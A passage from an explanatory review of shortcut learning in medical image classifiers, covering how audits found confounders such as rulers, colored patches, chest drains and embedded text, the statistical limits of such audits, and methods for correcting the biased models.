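The advantage of skull-stripping disappeared in the local scans, which gives this objection some support. Skull-stripping also produced systematically different brain volumes in the local scans than in ADNI, which could explain why the two black-and-white models did so badly. However, the local patients and healthy people came from two separate studies, so other differences between those studies may have contributed.

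### Colored patches beside benign moles

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested a known confounder, the colored patches that they describe as color calibration charts and Anders and colleagues call band-aids. In their selection of ISIC images, the patches appeared in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

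A standard classifier correctly identified 99.9% of the benign test images with a patch as benign, but only 53.7% of those without one. Some of this gap could exist because doctors used patches beside moles that were easier to recognize as benign. To isolate the effect of the patches, the researchers replaced them with generated skin. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.9% to 78.8%, still much higher than 53.7%. So the patches explain part of the gap, and the moles probably explain much of the rest.

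The more dangerous error is missing a melanoma. When Nauta and colleagues inserted patches into malignant images, the share that the classifier labeled malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. They had excluded images in which the patch covered part of the lesion. Filling the same areas with generated skin instead did not cause a similar drop.

A second classifier was trained with the patches removed from its training images, so it never learned to associate them with benign moles. Inserting patches still lowered its detection rate from 83.9% to 51.2%, possibly because they were unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity could also explain part of the first classifier's drop, so the shortcut may not account for all 69.5 points.

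The control experiments also suggested that rulers were a second confounder. To check that the generated skin didn't itself change the predictions, the researchers had filled random areas of images that had no patches. In a few of these images, the filled area happened to cover a ruler, and the predicted probability of malignancy fell.

### Dermatologists compare generated images

The audits described so far mostly tested a particular suspicion. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) searched in a more open-ended way, combining generated images with dermatologists' judgment. Their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes the results in detail.

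One audit examined five skin-image classifiers, including two smartphone apps and an early version of a product later approved in Europe. For each classifier, researchers trained image generators to make two altered versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Nobody specified which feature these counterfactual images should change. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of the images, without knowing which classifier they came from, and described the differences in their own words.

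Some of the differences were medically sound. The most common one for all five classifiers was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which usually made a malignant prediction more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. The classifiers also responded to the number of colors in a lesion, and some used irregular pigment patterns or a bluish-white veil. But for one classifier, darker pigmentation made a benign prediction more likely in images taken through a dermatoscope, a type of image absent from its training data.

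Other differences were in the skin around the lesion. Brown spots can indicate sun exposure, and hair can indicate where on the body the lesion is, so these cues may carry some information. But the researchers found no medical literature that recommends using them to diagnose melanoma. According to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), dermatologists wouldn't typically consider hair or pink skin around the lesion relevant.

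The pinkness often covered the whole image, which suggested a difference in lighting or color balance. To check this, the team digitally shifted the colors of 20,260 ISIC 2019 images. Pinker images received more benign predictions from one classifier and more malignant predictions from one of the apps, as the dermatologists' comparisons had implied. The largest change in a classifier's output was a decrease of 0.17.

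This confirms that the classifiers respond to color, but it doesn't show where they learned to, and the apps' developers haven't published their training data. A correlation between color balance and malignancy would be unsurprising in ISIC 2019, where image size and year predict malignancy.

Most of the other cues couldn't be confirmed in a similar way, because software couldn't reliably change one without changing others. DeGrave and colleagues also found that darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict malignancy, but they couldn't tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone, lighting or both.

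### Shortcuts inherited from a pretrained model

Developers often train only a small classifier on embeddings from a network that someone else trained. If the embeddings represent printed text strongly and signs of disease weakly, the classifier can easily learn to use the text. Another team using the same network for a different diagnosis may have the same problem.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such flaws in the pretrained networks themselves. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). Since these networks don't output a diagnosis, the researchers explained why a network represents two images as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adding up the products:

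y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′)

Here Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the embedding of image x. Suppose the first number responds to text and the second to cloudy lungs. If two X-rays have the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1), their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and 6 of the 7 come from text. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, traces each product back to pairs of regions in the two images.

The researchers applied this method to PubMedCLIP, a network trained to match radiology images with their captions. In the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays they show, the similarity came from text-like annotations in both images. Training on captions may encourage a network to represent text, because text in an image can help identify the right caption.

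They then trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings, using positive images from the same online repository that DeGrave and colleagues used. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It correctly classified every NIH image, all of which were negative, but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative images (40%) from the online repository.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these false alarms to PubMedCLIP's reliance on text. However, 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training images came from the NIH, and all the positive ones came from the online repository. Even with a better embedding, the classifier could have learned to treat the repository as a sign of COVID-19. The experiment therefore can't show whether the classifier inherited the flaw from PubMedCLIP or learned it from its own training data.

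The researchers used photographs of trucks to test more directly whether a classifier inherits flaws from the pretrained network it is built on. Similarity scores from CLIP, the general-purpose network from which PubMedCLIP was developed, depended partly on a logo in the corner of garbage truck photographs. Adding a logo to every truck photograph reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text raised accuracy with the logo to 85.0%. The logo hardly affected classifiers built on two networks trained without captions. In this case, the classifier did inherit the flaw from CLIP, and correcting CLIP fixed the classifier.

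BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, warns that such a flaw can spread to all the specialized models built on the same network. But how much harm it does depends on whether text correlates with the diagnosis in each model's task.

Medical evidence of inheritance is still limited. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that all the models tested did worse on images without chest drains. This is consistent with the models using drains as a shortcut, but the cases without drains may also be harder to diagnose.

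### Who noticed, and how they checked

The audits differ in how much the researchers suspected beforehand, and in what they needed besides images and diagnosis labels.

| Finding | Earlier suspicion | Additional information or work | Was the suspected feature changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers and positioning in COVID-19 X-rays | The two classes came from different sources | Source of each image; people who inspected the maps | Yes |
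| Sharpness and contrast in COVIDx | Both properties chosen in advance | Altered X-rays from another dataset | No |
| Cues outside the lungs in PadChest | Something outside the lungs | Lung masks drawn by software; one radiology resident | No, only the lungs were removed |
| Skull-stripping in brain scans | This step chosen in advance | Brain masks drawn by software | Yes, by retraining with and without it |
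| Patches beside benign moles | Already known | Masks of the patches | Yes |
| Pink images in skin classifiers | None specific | Two dermatologists comparing thousands of images | Yes |
| Text in PubMedCLIP | Text was a known problem in X-rays | People who inspected the explanations | Only for logos on trucks |

The skin classifier audit came closest to discovering a confounder without a candidate chosen in advance and then confirming it. It needed no presence labels for the original images but took far more expert work than the others. The shortcut detectives required no extra labels for the datasets they examined but could test only properties that the researchers had thought of and could imitate.

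Researchers' ability to confirm a confounder depended more on whether they could change it separately than on whether it had a clear outline. They could swap a marker, insert a patch or shift the color of a whole image. They couldn't similarly remove the unknown cues at the edges of the PadChest X-rays, so that finding remains the least specific of the seven.

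## What can an audit without annotation not establish?

Each of the clinical audits needed something besides images and diagnosis labels, such as a dermatologist's judgment or the source of each image. Better algorithms could replace some of this information, but some of it isn't in the dataset.

### Two explanations for the same images

Suppose every malignant mole in a dataset has a ragged edge and a ruler beside it, and every benign mole has neither. The rules "ragged edge means malignant" and "ruler means malignant" then give the same answer for every image. Worst-group accuracy can't distinguish the two rules, because the dataset has no malignant images without a ruler. Choosing the right rule requires knowing that a ruler isn't a sign of disease, which the dataset alone can't establish.

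A few exceptions aren't enough to solve the problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two yes-or-no features that often disagree. In a medical version, the features are a ragged edge and a blue tint, and the dataset has 10,000 images, half from each of two clinics. A feature matches the diagnosis if it is present in a malignant image or absent from a benign one.

| Features that match the diagnosis | Images |
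|---|---|
| Both | 6,375 |
| Only the ragged edge | 1,125 |
| Only the blue tint | 2,125 |
| Neither | 375 |

The edge matches in 75% of the images and the tint in 85%. Two different situations would produce exactly these counts:

- The edge is a real sign of cancer and matches 75% of the time at both clinics. The tint comes from the camera and matches 80% of the time at one clinic and 90% at the other.
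- The tint is a real sign and matches 85% of the time at both clinics. The ragged edge comes from image-processing software and matches 80% of the time at one clinic and 70% at the other.

An auditor who picked the better predictor would choose the tint in both situations. Mutual information has the same weakness. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that some spurious visual features in a dataset of films carried more information about the genre than several legitimate ones did. But an auditor who knew which clinic each image came from could check which feature has the same match rate at both clinics.

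Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For data pooled from several sources, another process with different stable features could always produce the same images and labels. Algorithms that seem to work without source labels therefore depend on a built-in assumption. For example, EIIL, the method introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), infers the sources from the behavior of a reference model. It works best if that model relies only on the spurious feature, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

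Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on pictures of colored digits. When shape was the stable feature, its test accuracy was 67.2%. When color was the stable feature instead, EIIL still relied on shape, and its accuracy was 17.8%. A method that knew the source of each picture reached 66.4% in the first test and 84.7% in the second.

Knowing the sources isn't always enough either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, in a simplified mathematical model, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data if the spurious correlation is the same at every source. A few sources that differ can therefore be more informative than many similar ones. For example, one emergency department that takes X-rays before treatment would help to separate pneumothorax from the drain used to treat it, but a hundred hospitals that take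 them after inserting the drain would not.

Comparing hospitals also assumes that the real signs of a disease look the same everywhere. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can fail. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors in another, the disease itself will look different in the two sets of scans.

Jones and colleagues also give pairs of clinical examples that the data alone can't distinguish. In one pair, the prevalence of a disease in the dataset varies with a patient characteristic. Age is associated with Alzheimer's disease because it is a real risk factor, so a model should use it. Race may be associated with skin cancer because some patients have less access to a dermatologist, and a model that learned this association would be wrong in a clinic with equal access. Jones and colleagues suggest telling such cases apart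 by asking whether the association will persist where the model is used, whether a biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would accept its use.

Wrong labels can also mislead an auditor. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, relabeled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained models on the altered labels. Accuracy measured against the correct labels fell significantly only when the images made it easy to recognize the group. An auditor with only the altered labels would have had no correct ones to compare them with.

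An experiment can sometimes show whether a feature is spurious or a genuine sign of disease. In the study of surgical ink, researchers photographed the same moles with and without ink, so the diagnosis couldn't have changed. Editing a ruler out of an existing image tests only whether the model uses rulers. This doesn't establish that the feature is spurious, because a model could equally depend on a genuine sign.

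### When the audit finds nothing

If an artifact occurs in 1% of images, the chance that a random sample of 50 heatmaps includes no example of it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Ink marks appear in 621 of the 25,331 ISIC 2019 images, so a random sample of 50 images would include none with ink marks about 29% of the time.

A larger sample gives an upper limit on how common the artifact can be. If a reviewer finds no cases in n random images, the 95% limit p satisfies

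(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 300 images the limit is 1%, and in a dataset the size of ISIC 2019 that still allows about 250 images with the artifact. The limit also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every case. If they notice only half, it doubles to 2%.

The limit can be much higher within one diagnosis. If 10% of the images are malignant, a random sample of 300 contains only about 30 malignant ones, and the artifact could be present in almost 10% of malignant images. An auditor can avoid this problem by sampling each diagnosis separately.

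Clustering can find artifacts more reliably than random inspection because the algorithm processes every image. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have an artifact, and an auditor divides the images into 20 groups and opens ten from each. If the 100 images form their own group, the auditor will open ten of them. If they are spread evenly across the groups, the 200 opened images are about as informative as a random sample, and there is a 13% chance that none of them has the artifact.

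To calculate an upper limit from the clusters, the auditor would need to know how likely the method is to group the artifact. Nobody can know that for an unidentified confounder, and in tests with planted confounders, the groups ranged from nearly perfect to unusable. A random sample is less efficient, but its limit applies to any feature the reviewer can recognize, including features the model doesn't use, so it makes sense to inspect both.

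### Another model may use something else

Lin and colleagues' colored digits show how much an audit's findings depend on the model examined. When shape was the stable feature, a model they trained in the standard way had 14.5% accuracy on pictures where the link between color and label was mostly reversed, so it had relied mainly on color. A model trained with EIIL on the same training data relied mainly on shape. An auditor who examined only the EIIL model could easily have concluded that color wasn't a problem in this dataset.

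A developer who retrains a model, even on the same images, needs to test again whether it relies on spurious correlations. Examining several different models takes more work, but it gives a dataset's auditor more chances to notice a confounder.

### Unusual medicine and ordinary shortcuts

Pahde and colleagues point out that unusual model behavior can be clinically valid but rarely needed. For example, the ten malignant images without a ruler in the invented dataset might show melanomas on the soles of the feet, which the model recognizes by their pigment pattern. Clustering would then put these valid predictions in the small, unusual group and the predictions based on the shortcut in the large one, so auditors also need to examine typical predictions, for instance with PCX.

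A model's performance on each group doesn't show which groups are suspicious either. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) reports that models detected about 70% of melanomas on average, but 53% of those with pen marks and 80% of those on palms and soles. In the training data, pen marks were more common with other diagnoses, and lesions on palms and soles were more often melanoma. Each correlation could have shifted the detection rate for its group, but only the pen marks are clearly artifacts.

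Bissoto treats the 80% as inflated performance, while Pavlak and colleagues treat the mole's position on the body as clinically relevant. Both views are reasonable, because a position can be useful evidence and still be overrepresented among the melanoma cases in a particular dataset. Specialists reviewing the same cluster could therefore disagree about whether it reflects a spurious correlation.

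### Features that change between runs

Sparse autoencoders add another source of uncertainty, because two training runs that differ only in their random initialization can produce different features. Researchers usually compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions, often counting 0.7 or more as a match.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on a small language model with 64, 128 or 256 features active at a time, with three training runs at each setting. With 64 active features, about 64% of the features in one run had a match in both of the others. The share was 56% with 128 active features and 3% with 256, where it was low partly because most features were almost never active.

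Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has learned consistent features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed its input almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

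A feature that fails to reappear when an autoencoder is retrained isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same language model. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. But the unstable features from different runs covered much the same part of the network's internal space.

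Two runs can find directions that don't match but can represent the same information. For example, suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No direction in the second run has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the first, so none match, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, the unstable features were on average active less than half as often as the stable ones. This could be a problem for audits, because a feature for a rare artifact would also be active only rarely, and so might be unstable too. An auditor can repeat the training and check whether the same images keep appearing together, even if no single feature matches.

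More consistent methods are becoming available. Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) replaced the autoencoder's one-step encoder with a separate optimization for each input. Their method found about 9,000 consistent features out of 12,288 on CLIP, the general-purpose image network, compared with about 4,000 for a standard autoencoder. In artificial data with known features, more consistent methods also tended to recover those features better. But Choi and colleagues note that consistency alone doesn't prove a feature is real. Consistency also doesn't distinguish a confounder from medical evidence, since a feature that detects rulers could reappear in every run.

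None of these four studies used medical images, so the rates could be different for X-rays or skin photographs.

### Trying many settings

An auditor who doesn't know the confounder also doesn't know which layer or clustering method will reveal it. Trying every combination of five layers, four cluster counts and three attribution methods gives 60 analyses. If the analyses were independent and each had a 5% chance of producing a convincing but accidental pattern, the chance of at least one such pattern would be 95%. Analyses of the same images overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but probably still far above 5%.

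Researchers sometimes avoid this search by using labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) points out that methods designed to find groups without labels often use labeled validation data to choose when in training to intervene. Someone without such labels can't choose the timing this way.

The remedy is to set some patients aside before the audit begins. The auditor explores the remaining data freely and then writes down a specific claim, such as "rulers are more common beside malignant moles". They test that claim once on the patients they set aside, with a stricter threshold if there are several claims. The data has to be split by patient, because otherwise photographs of the same mole could end up in both sets.

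Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, used this approach to search for early signs of disease. They tested 4,285 features from radiology reports, scans and lab results against 141 later diagnoses, which gave 604,185 pairs. With an ordinary 5% threshold, about 30,000 pairs could have passed by chance. They therefore divided that threshold by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction), and 4,463 associations passed.

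Holland and colleagues found that 69.3% of these associations also held in an internal group of patients they had set aside, and 74.3% held at another site. They attribute the higher figure to the second group's larger size, so an association that does not hold in a small group may still be real.

An association that holds up in new patients is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still not be medically meaningful. Some of the features represented tubes and drains, which could predict later illness at any hospital that uses them. If an association fails at another hospital, that counts against a proposed sign of disease but not against a confounder, whose correlation is expected to disappear in other data. An auditor should therefore confirm a confounder on held-out patients from the same dataset.

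### Testing a suspicion with a few hundred labels

These limits matter less if the auditor uses the methods to generate hypotheses and then labels some images to test them. Suppose a cluster suggests that rulers are linked to melanoma. The auditor draws 200 malignant and 200 benign images at random from the held-out patients and asks someone who can't see the diagnosis to mark which images contain a ruler. At ten seconds per image, the marking takes a little over an hour, compared with about 70 hours for all of ISIC 2019. If 60 malignant and 24 benign images have a ruler, the difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 26.

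The images have to be a random sample. Images that rank highest for rulers help find more examples, but they would distort an estimate of how common rulers are with each diagnosis.

The identifiability problem is also less serious for many artifacts than it might seem from the mathematics. People can tell that a ruler isn't a symptom without data from a second hospital. The problem matters most for features such as redness or the outline of the brain, which can be signs of disease or products of how the image was made.

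| Finding | What it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A heatmap highlights a ruler | The model may respond to rulers | Remove and insert rulers, and compare with changes to random areas of the same size |
| A cluster of images shares a feature | The feature is in the dataset | Label a random sample from each diagnosis |
| An autoencoder feature responds to rulers | The network represents rulers | Repeat the training and check whether the same images appear together |
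| An unusual group has correct predictions | The model may use a different strategy for these images | Ask a specialist, and examine the typical predictions too |
| Held-out images confirm that the feature correlates with the diagnosis | The correlation in this dataset is unlikely to be chance | Ask clinicians whether it is evidence, and compare hospitals with different practices |
| Changing the feature changes the predictions | This model relies on the feature, if the edit changed nothing else | Compare error rates with and without the feature, and test other models |
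| No cluster looks suspicious | The auditor saw no problem in the images they opened | Inspect a random sample, then try another layer or model |
| No cases in 300 random images | A recognizable artifact probably affects less than about 1% of the dataset | Sample each diagnosis and hospital separately |

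## How do audit findings help to correct the data or the model?

A developer who has confirmed that a model relies on rulers can change the data, the training or the finished model. The options depend on how precisely the audit located the confounder.

| What the auditor has | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| A description of the confounder | Collect the missing combinations, such as benign moles with a ruler |
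| Masks of the artifact | Erase it, or penalize the model for using those pixels |
| A presence label for every image | Rebalance the training data, or train for the worst group |
| Presence labels for a sample of images | Retrain the last layer on a balanced sample, or suppress the confounder's direction inside the model |
| No labels, but an expert who can judge edited images | Generate the missing combinations and ask the expert to check them |

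### Changing the data

The simplest remedy is to delete every image that contains the confounder. In the invented ruler dataset, this would leave 490 benign images but only 10 malignant ones. Anders and colleagues point out that deletion also discards useful features and that retraining from scratch can take a lot of computation.

Erasing the artifact avoids discarding images, but a model that never sees an artifact doesn't learn to ignore it. Nauta and colleagues trained a second classifier on skin images without colored patches, and it still missed many more melanomas when they inserted patches. Erasing also fails when the artifact covers the lesion or has no outline, as with a color cast.

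New images that break the correlation are better. Clinic staff could photograph each mole twice, with and without a ruler. Chest drains are harder to separate from the disease. Doctors can't leave a pneumothorax untreated to build a dataset, so the developer would need X-rays taken before treatment.

If new images aren't available, the developer can rebalance the existing ones by showing the model the rare combinations more often. In the ruler dataset, each of the 20 exceptions would have to appear 49 times as often as the other images. A network can easily memorize 20 images, so rebalancing works better when the small groups contain more variety.

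*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares rebalancing with methods that separate the confounder from the diagnosis inside the model. In one task, models had to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert X-rays. The researchers selected the training images so that sex and diagnosis matched in 95% of them, then reversed the correlation in one of the test sets. In the second medical task, models had to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial noise pattern as the confounder.

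The disentanglement methods split the network's internal representation into a part z₁ for the diagnosis and a part z₂ for the confounder. Most of them add a penalty for any statistical dependence between the two:

L = L_class + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

L_class is the error in predicting the diagnosis and the confounder, D measures the dependence between z₁ and z₂, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is high when pairs of images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and zero only if z₁ and z₂ are independent. Another is an estimate of mutual information computed by an extra network. Adversarial training instead keeps a single representation and trains it so that the confounder can't be predicted from it.

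| Method | AUC, X-rays, reversed test | AUC, eye scans, reversed test | Sex predicted from the diagnosis part | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
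| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is well within the variation between training runs. Adding distance correlation removed more information about sex from the diagnosis part, where chance is 50%, but this made little difference to the diagnoses. Distance correlation seems to have helped more with the eye scans, although the results for rebalancing alone varied widely there.

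All of these methods need a confounder label for every training image. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, but rarely whether a photograph contains a ruler.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) also needs a group label for every image. Instead of minimizing the average error, or loss, it minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss:

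minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers and L_g is the average loss in group g. Suppose the ruler rule has a loss of 0.05 in the two large groups and 3 in the two small ones. The worst-group loss is 3, but the average loss is only about 0.11, so standard training would do little to change the rule. Delzer and Bender used a version that trains on all groups and gives more weight to those with high losses. The model can still reduce the loss by memorizing the small groups, so the method also needs strong regularization, a restriction that makes memorizing harder.

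Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using an equal number of images from each group. It assumes that the network already recognizes the medical evidence but gives the confounder too much weight. The size of the smallest group limits how many images DFR can use. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the limit was eight images per group, or 32 in total. The uncorrected models usually classified all 32 correctly, so DFR had almost no errors to learn from.

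DFR's developers recommend using images that the model hasn't seen. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data, which probably put DFR at a disadvantage.

### Penalizing or removing the confounder inside the model

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) uses masks of the artifact. In simplified form, it trains the model with

L = L_class + λ Σₚ (Mₚ · ∂f/∂xₚ)²

L_class is now the ordinary classification loss. Mₚ is 1 if pixel p belongs to the artifact and 0 otherwise, and ∂f/∂xₚ is how quickly the diagnosis score changes with that pixel's value. Anders and colleagues caution that such penalties can't guarantee a correction, because altering a model can completely change its attribution maps while leaving its predictions the same.

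Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) needs no masks. It uses the confounder's CAV to change the activations a of every image:

a′ = a − (h · a − h · z) h

Here h is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the artifact. The formula sets every image's value along the CAV to the average for images without the artifact.

Suppose one unit responds to rulers and another to ragged edges, and z is (1, 2). An image with a ruler has activations (6, 2). If the CAV is (1, 0), it points only toward rulers, so the correction lowers the ruler activation to its normal value of 1 and leaves the edge activation at 2.

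If the CAV is (0.8, 0.6) instead, it points partly toward ragged edges. Then h · a is 6 and h · z is 2, so the result is (6, 2) − 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, −0.4). Part of the ruler signal remains, and the edge signal is gone. Even an image with a very ragged edge and no ruler changes, from (1, 7) to (−1.4, 5.2).

Pahde and colleagues call such harm to valid features "collateral damage". A reactive variant of P-ClArC limits it by changing only images that meet a condition, such as a high score along the CAV. But the condition also depends on the CAV's quality. In the example, the image with no ruler scores 5 along the imprecise CAV and the ruler image scores 6, so the reactive variant might change both.

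Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) trains the model to become less sensitive to the CAV:

L = L_class + λ (h · ∇f(a))²

The expression in parentheses is the sensitivity S(x) from the earlier discussion of CAVs. Reducing it from 4.25 to 0.5 would lower the penalty from about 18λ to 0.25λ. Unlike P-ClArC, this method changes the network's weights, so the network can learn to use other features. The developer can also restrict the penalty to certain diagnoses, which helps if a feature is spurious for one disease but genuine evidence for another.

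Pahde and colleagues compared these methods on ResNet50 models with planted artifacts. The table shows each model's accuracy first on images without the artifact, then on images with the artifact inserted regardless of diagnosis.

| Method | Microscope circle, skin | Timestamp, endoscopy | Brightness, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| RRR with true masks | 84% / 51% | 97% / 82% | not applicable |
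| P-ClArC | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |
| RR-ClArC | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |

RR-ClArC worked best on all three artifacts and barely lowered accuracy on clean images. P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean endoscopy images from 97% to 83%, and its reactive variant restored it. But the reactive variant hardly improved on P-ClArC for images with the artifact, because it applies essentially the same correction to them. On skin images with the circle, its accuracy was still only 60%.

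RRR can also use masks derived automatically from the CAV. With these masks, Pahde and colleagues measured an accuracy of 43% to 44% on skin images with the circle, compared with 51% with the true masks. The automatic masks therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement that the true masks did, even though they mostly capture only the circle's border, not the whole black area.

### Generating the missing combinations

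Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs neither masks nor group labels. An image generator edits each training image until the model changes its prediction. A teacher, who could be a doctor, then decides whether the diagnosis has really changed. If the generator adds a ruler to a benign mole and the model switches to "malignant", the teacher still labels the mole benign. The method then adds the edited image to the training data as a benign mole with a ruler, a combination the dataset lacked. If the edit turned the mole into a convincing melanoma, the method discards the image.

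This can work even if the original data contain no exceptions, in which case Group DRO and DFR have nothing to learn from. It also doesn't require anyone to name the confounder in advance.

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, however, the teacher was another model, called an oracle, trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation. A developer with enough data to train an oracle could use the oracle itself. The experiments therefore show what CFKD could do with a reliable expert as the teacher. An expert who spent ten seconds on each edit would need about 11 hours for 1,000 images with four edits each.

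### How well the corrections worked

Delzer and Bender applied five methods to the biased models described earlier. The table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. Where two numbers appear, the first is with true group labels and the second with labels from SpRAy. A single number for a method other than CFKD means that SpRAy gave no usable labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
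|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two small groups | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one small group | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, two small groups | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, one small group | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
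| Blond, two small groups | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, one small group | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, two small groups | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, one small group | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

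CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine cases. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so an independent comparison would be useful. RR-ClArC did best on Camelyon17 with two small groups, raising the average from 55.3% to 81.3% and worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 68.7%. That result required true labels, because SpRAy couldn't produce usable ones for this dataset. An auditor who didn't know which hospital each tissue image came from couldn't have repeated it.

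Both of these methods failed on Camelyon17 when one group was small. CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender found the edited tissue images plausible but couldn't tell whether the edits were medically correct, and they never found out why CFKD failed.

The averages can also hide harm to one group. On Smiling with two small groups and true labels, Group DRO raised the average from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%.

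SpRAy's labels usually gave smaller improvements than true labels, and on Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels performed worse than no correction. But the Follicles test set had only about 150 images, so small differences on it are weak evidence.

### Group labels from 40 images

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labeling work by having a person label only ten images from each of the four groups. A pretrained medical image network converts these images into embeddings, and the method computes one average embedding for the images with the confounder and another for those without it. It then gives every other training image the label of the nearer average.

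SpurCon then trains a small network on top of the embeddings to move images with the same diagnosis closer together. The pull is strongest between images of the same patient that differ only in the confounder, such as one X-ray with a chest drain and one without.

The predicted labels had an AUC of 0.973 for medical devices in CheXpert X-rays and 0.809 for rulers in ISIC 2020, a later skin dataset. Despite the high AUC for devices, the method mislabeled many of the X-rays that matter most, those showing pneumothorax without a device. The training and validation data contained 690 of these, but the method assigned only 307 X-rays to this group, so it mislabeled at least 383, more than half.

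| Method | CheXpert, worst group | CheXpert, AUC | ISIC 2020, worst group | ISIC 2020, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 35.6% | 0.690 | 0.0% | 0.863 |
| Same classifier with reweighted groups | 71.0% | 0.888 | 58.6% | 0.835 |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 0.889 | 65.0% | 0.848 |

On CheXpert, the imperfect labels were still very useful, but almost all of the improvement came from weighting the groups equally. SpurCon's additional training added only two points.

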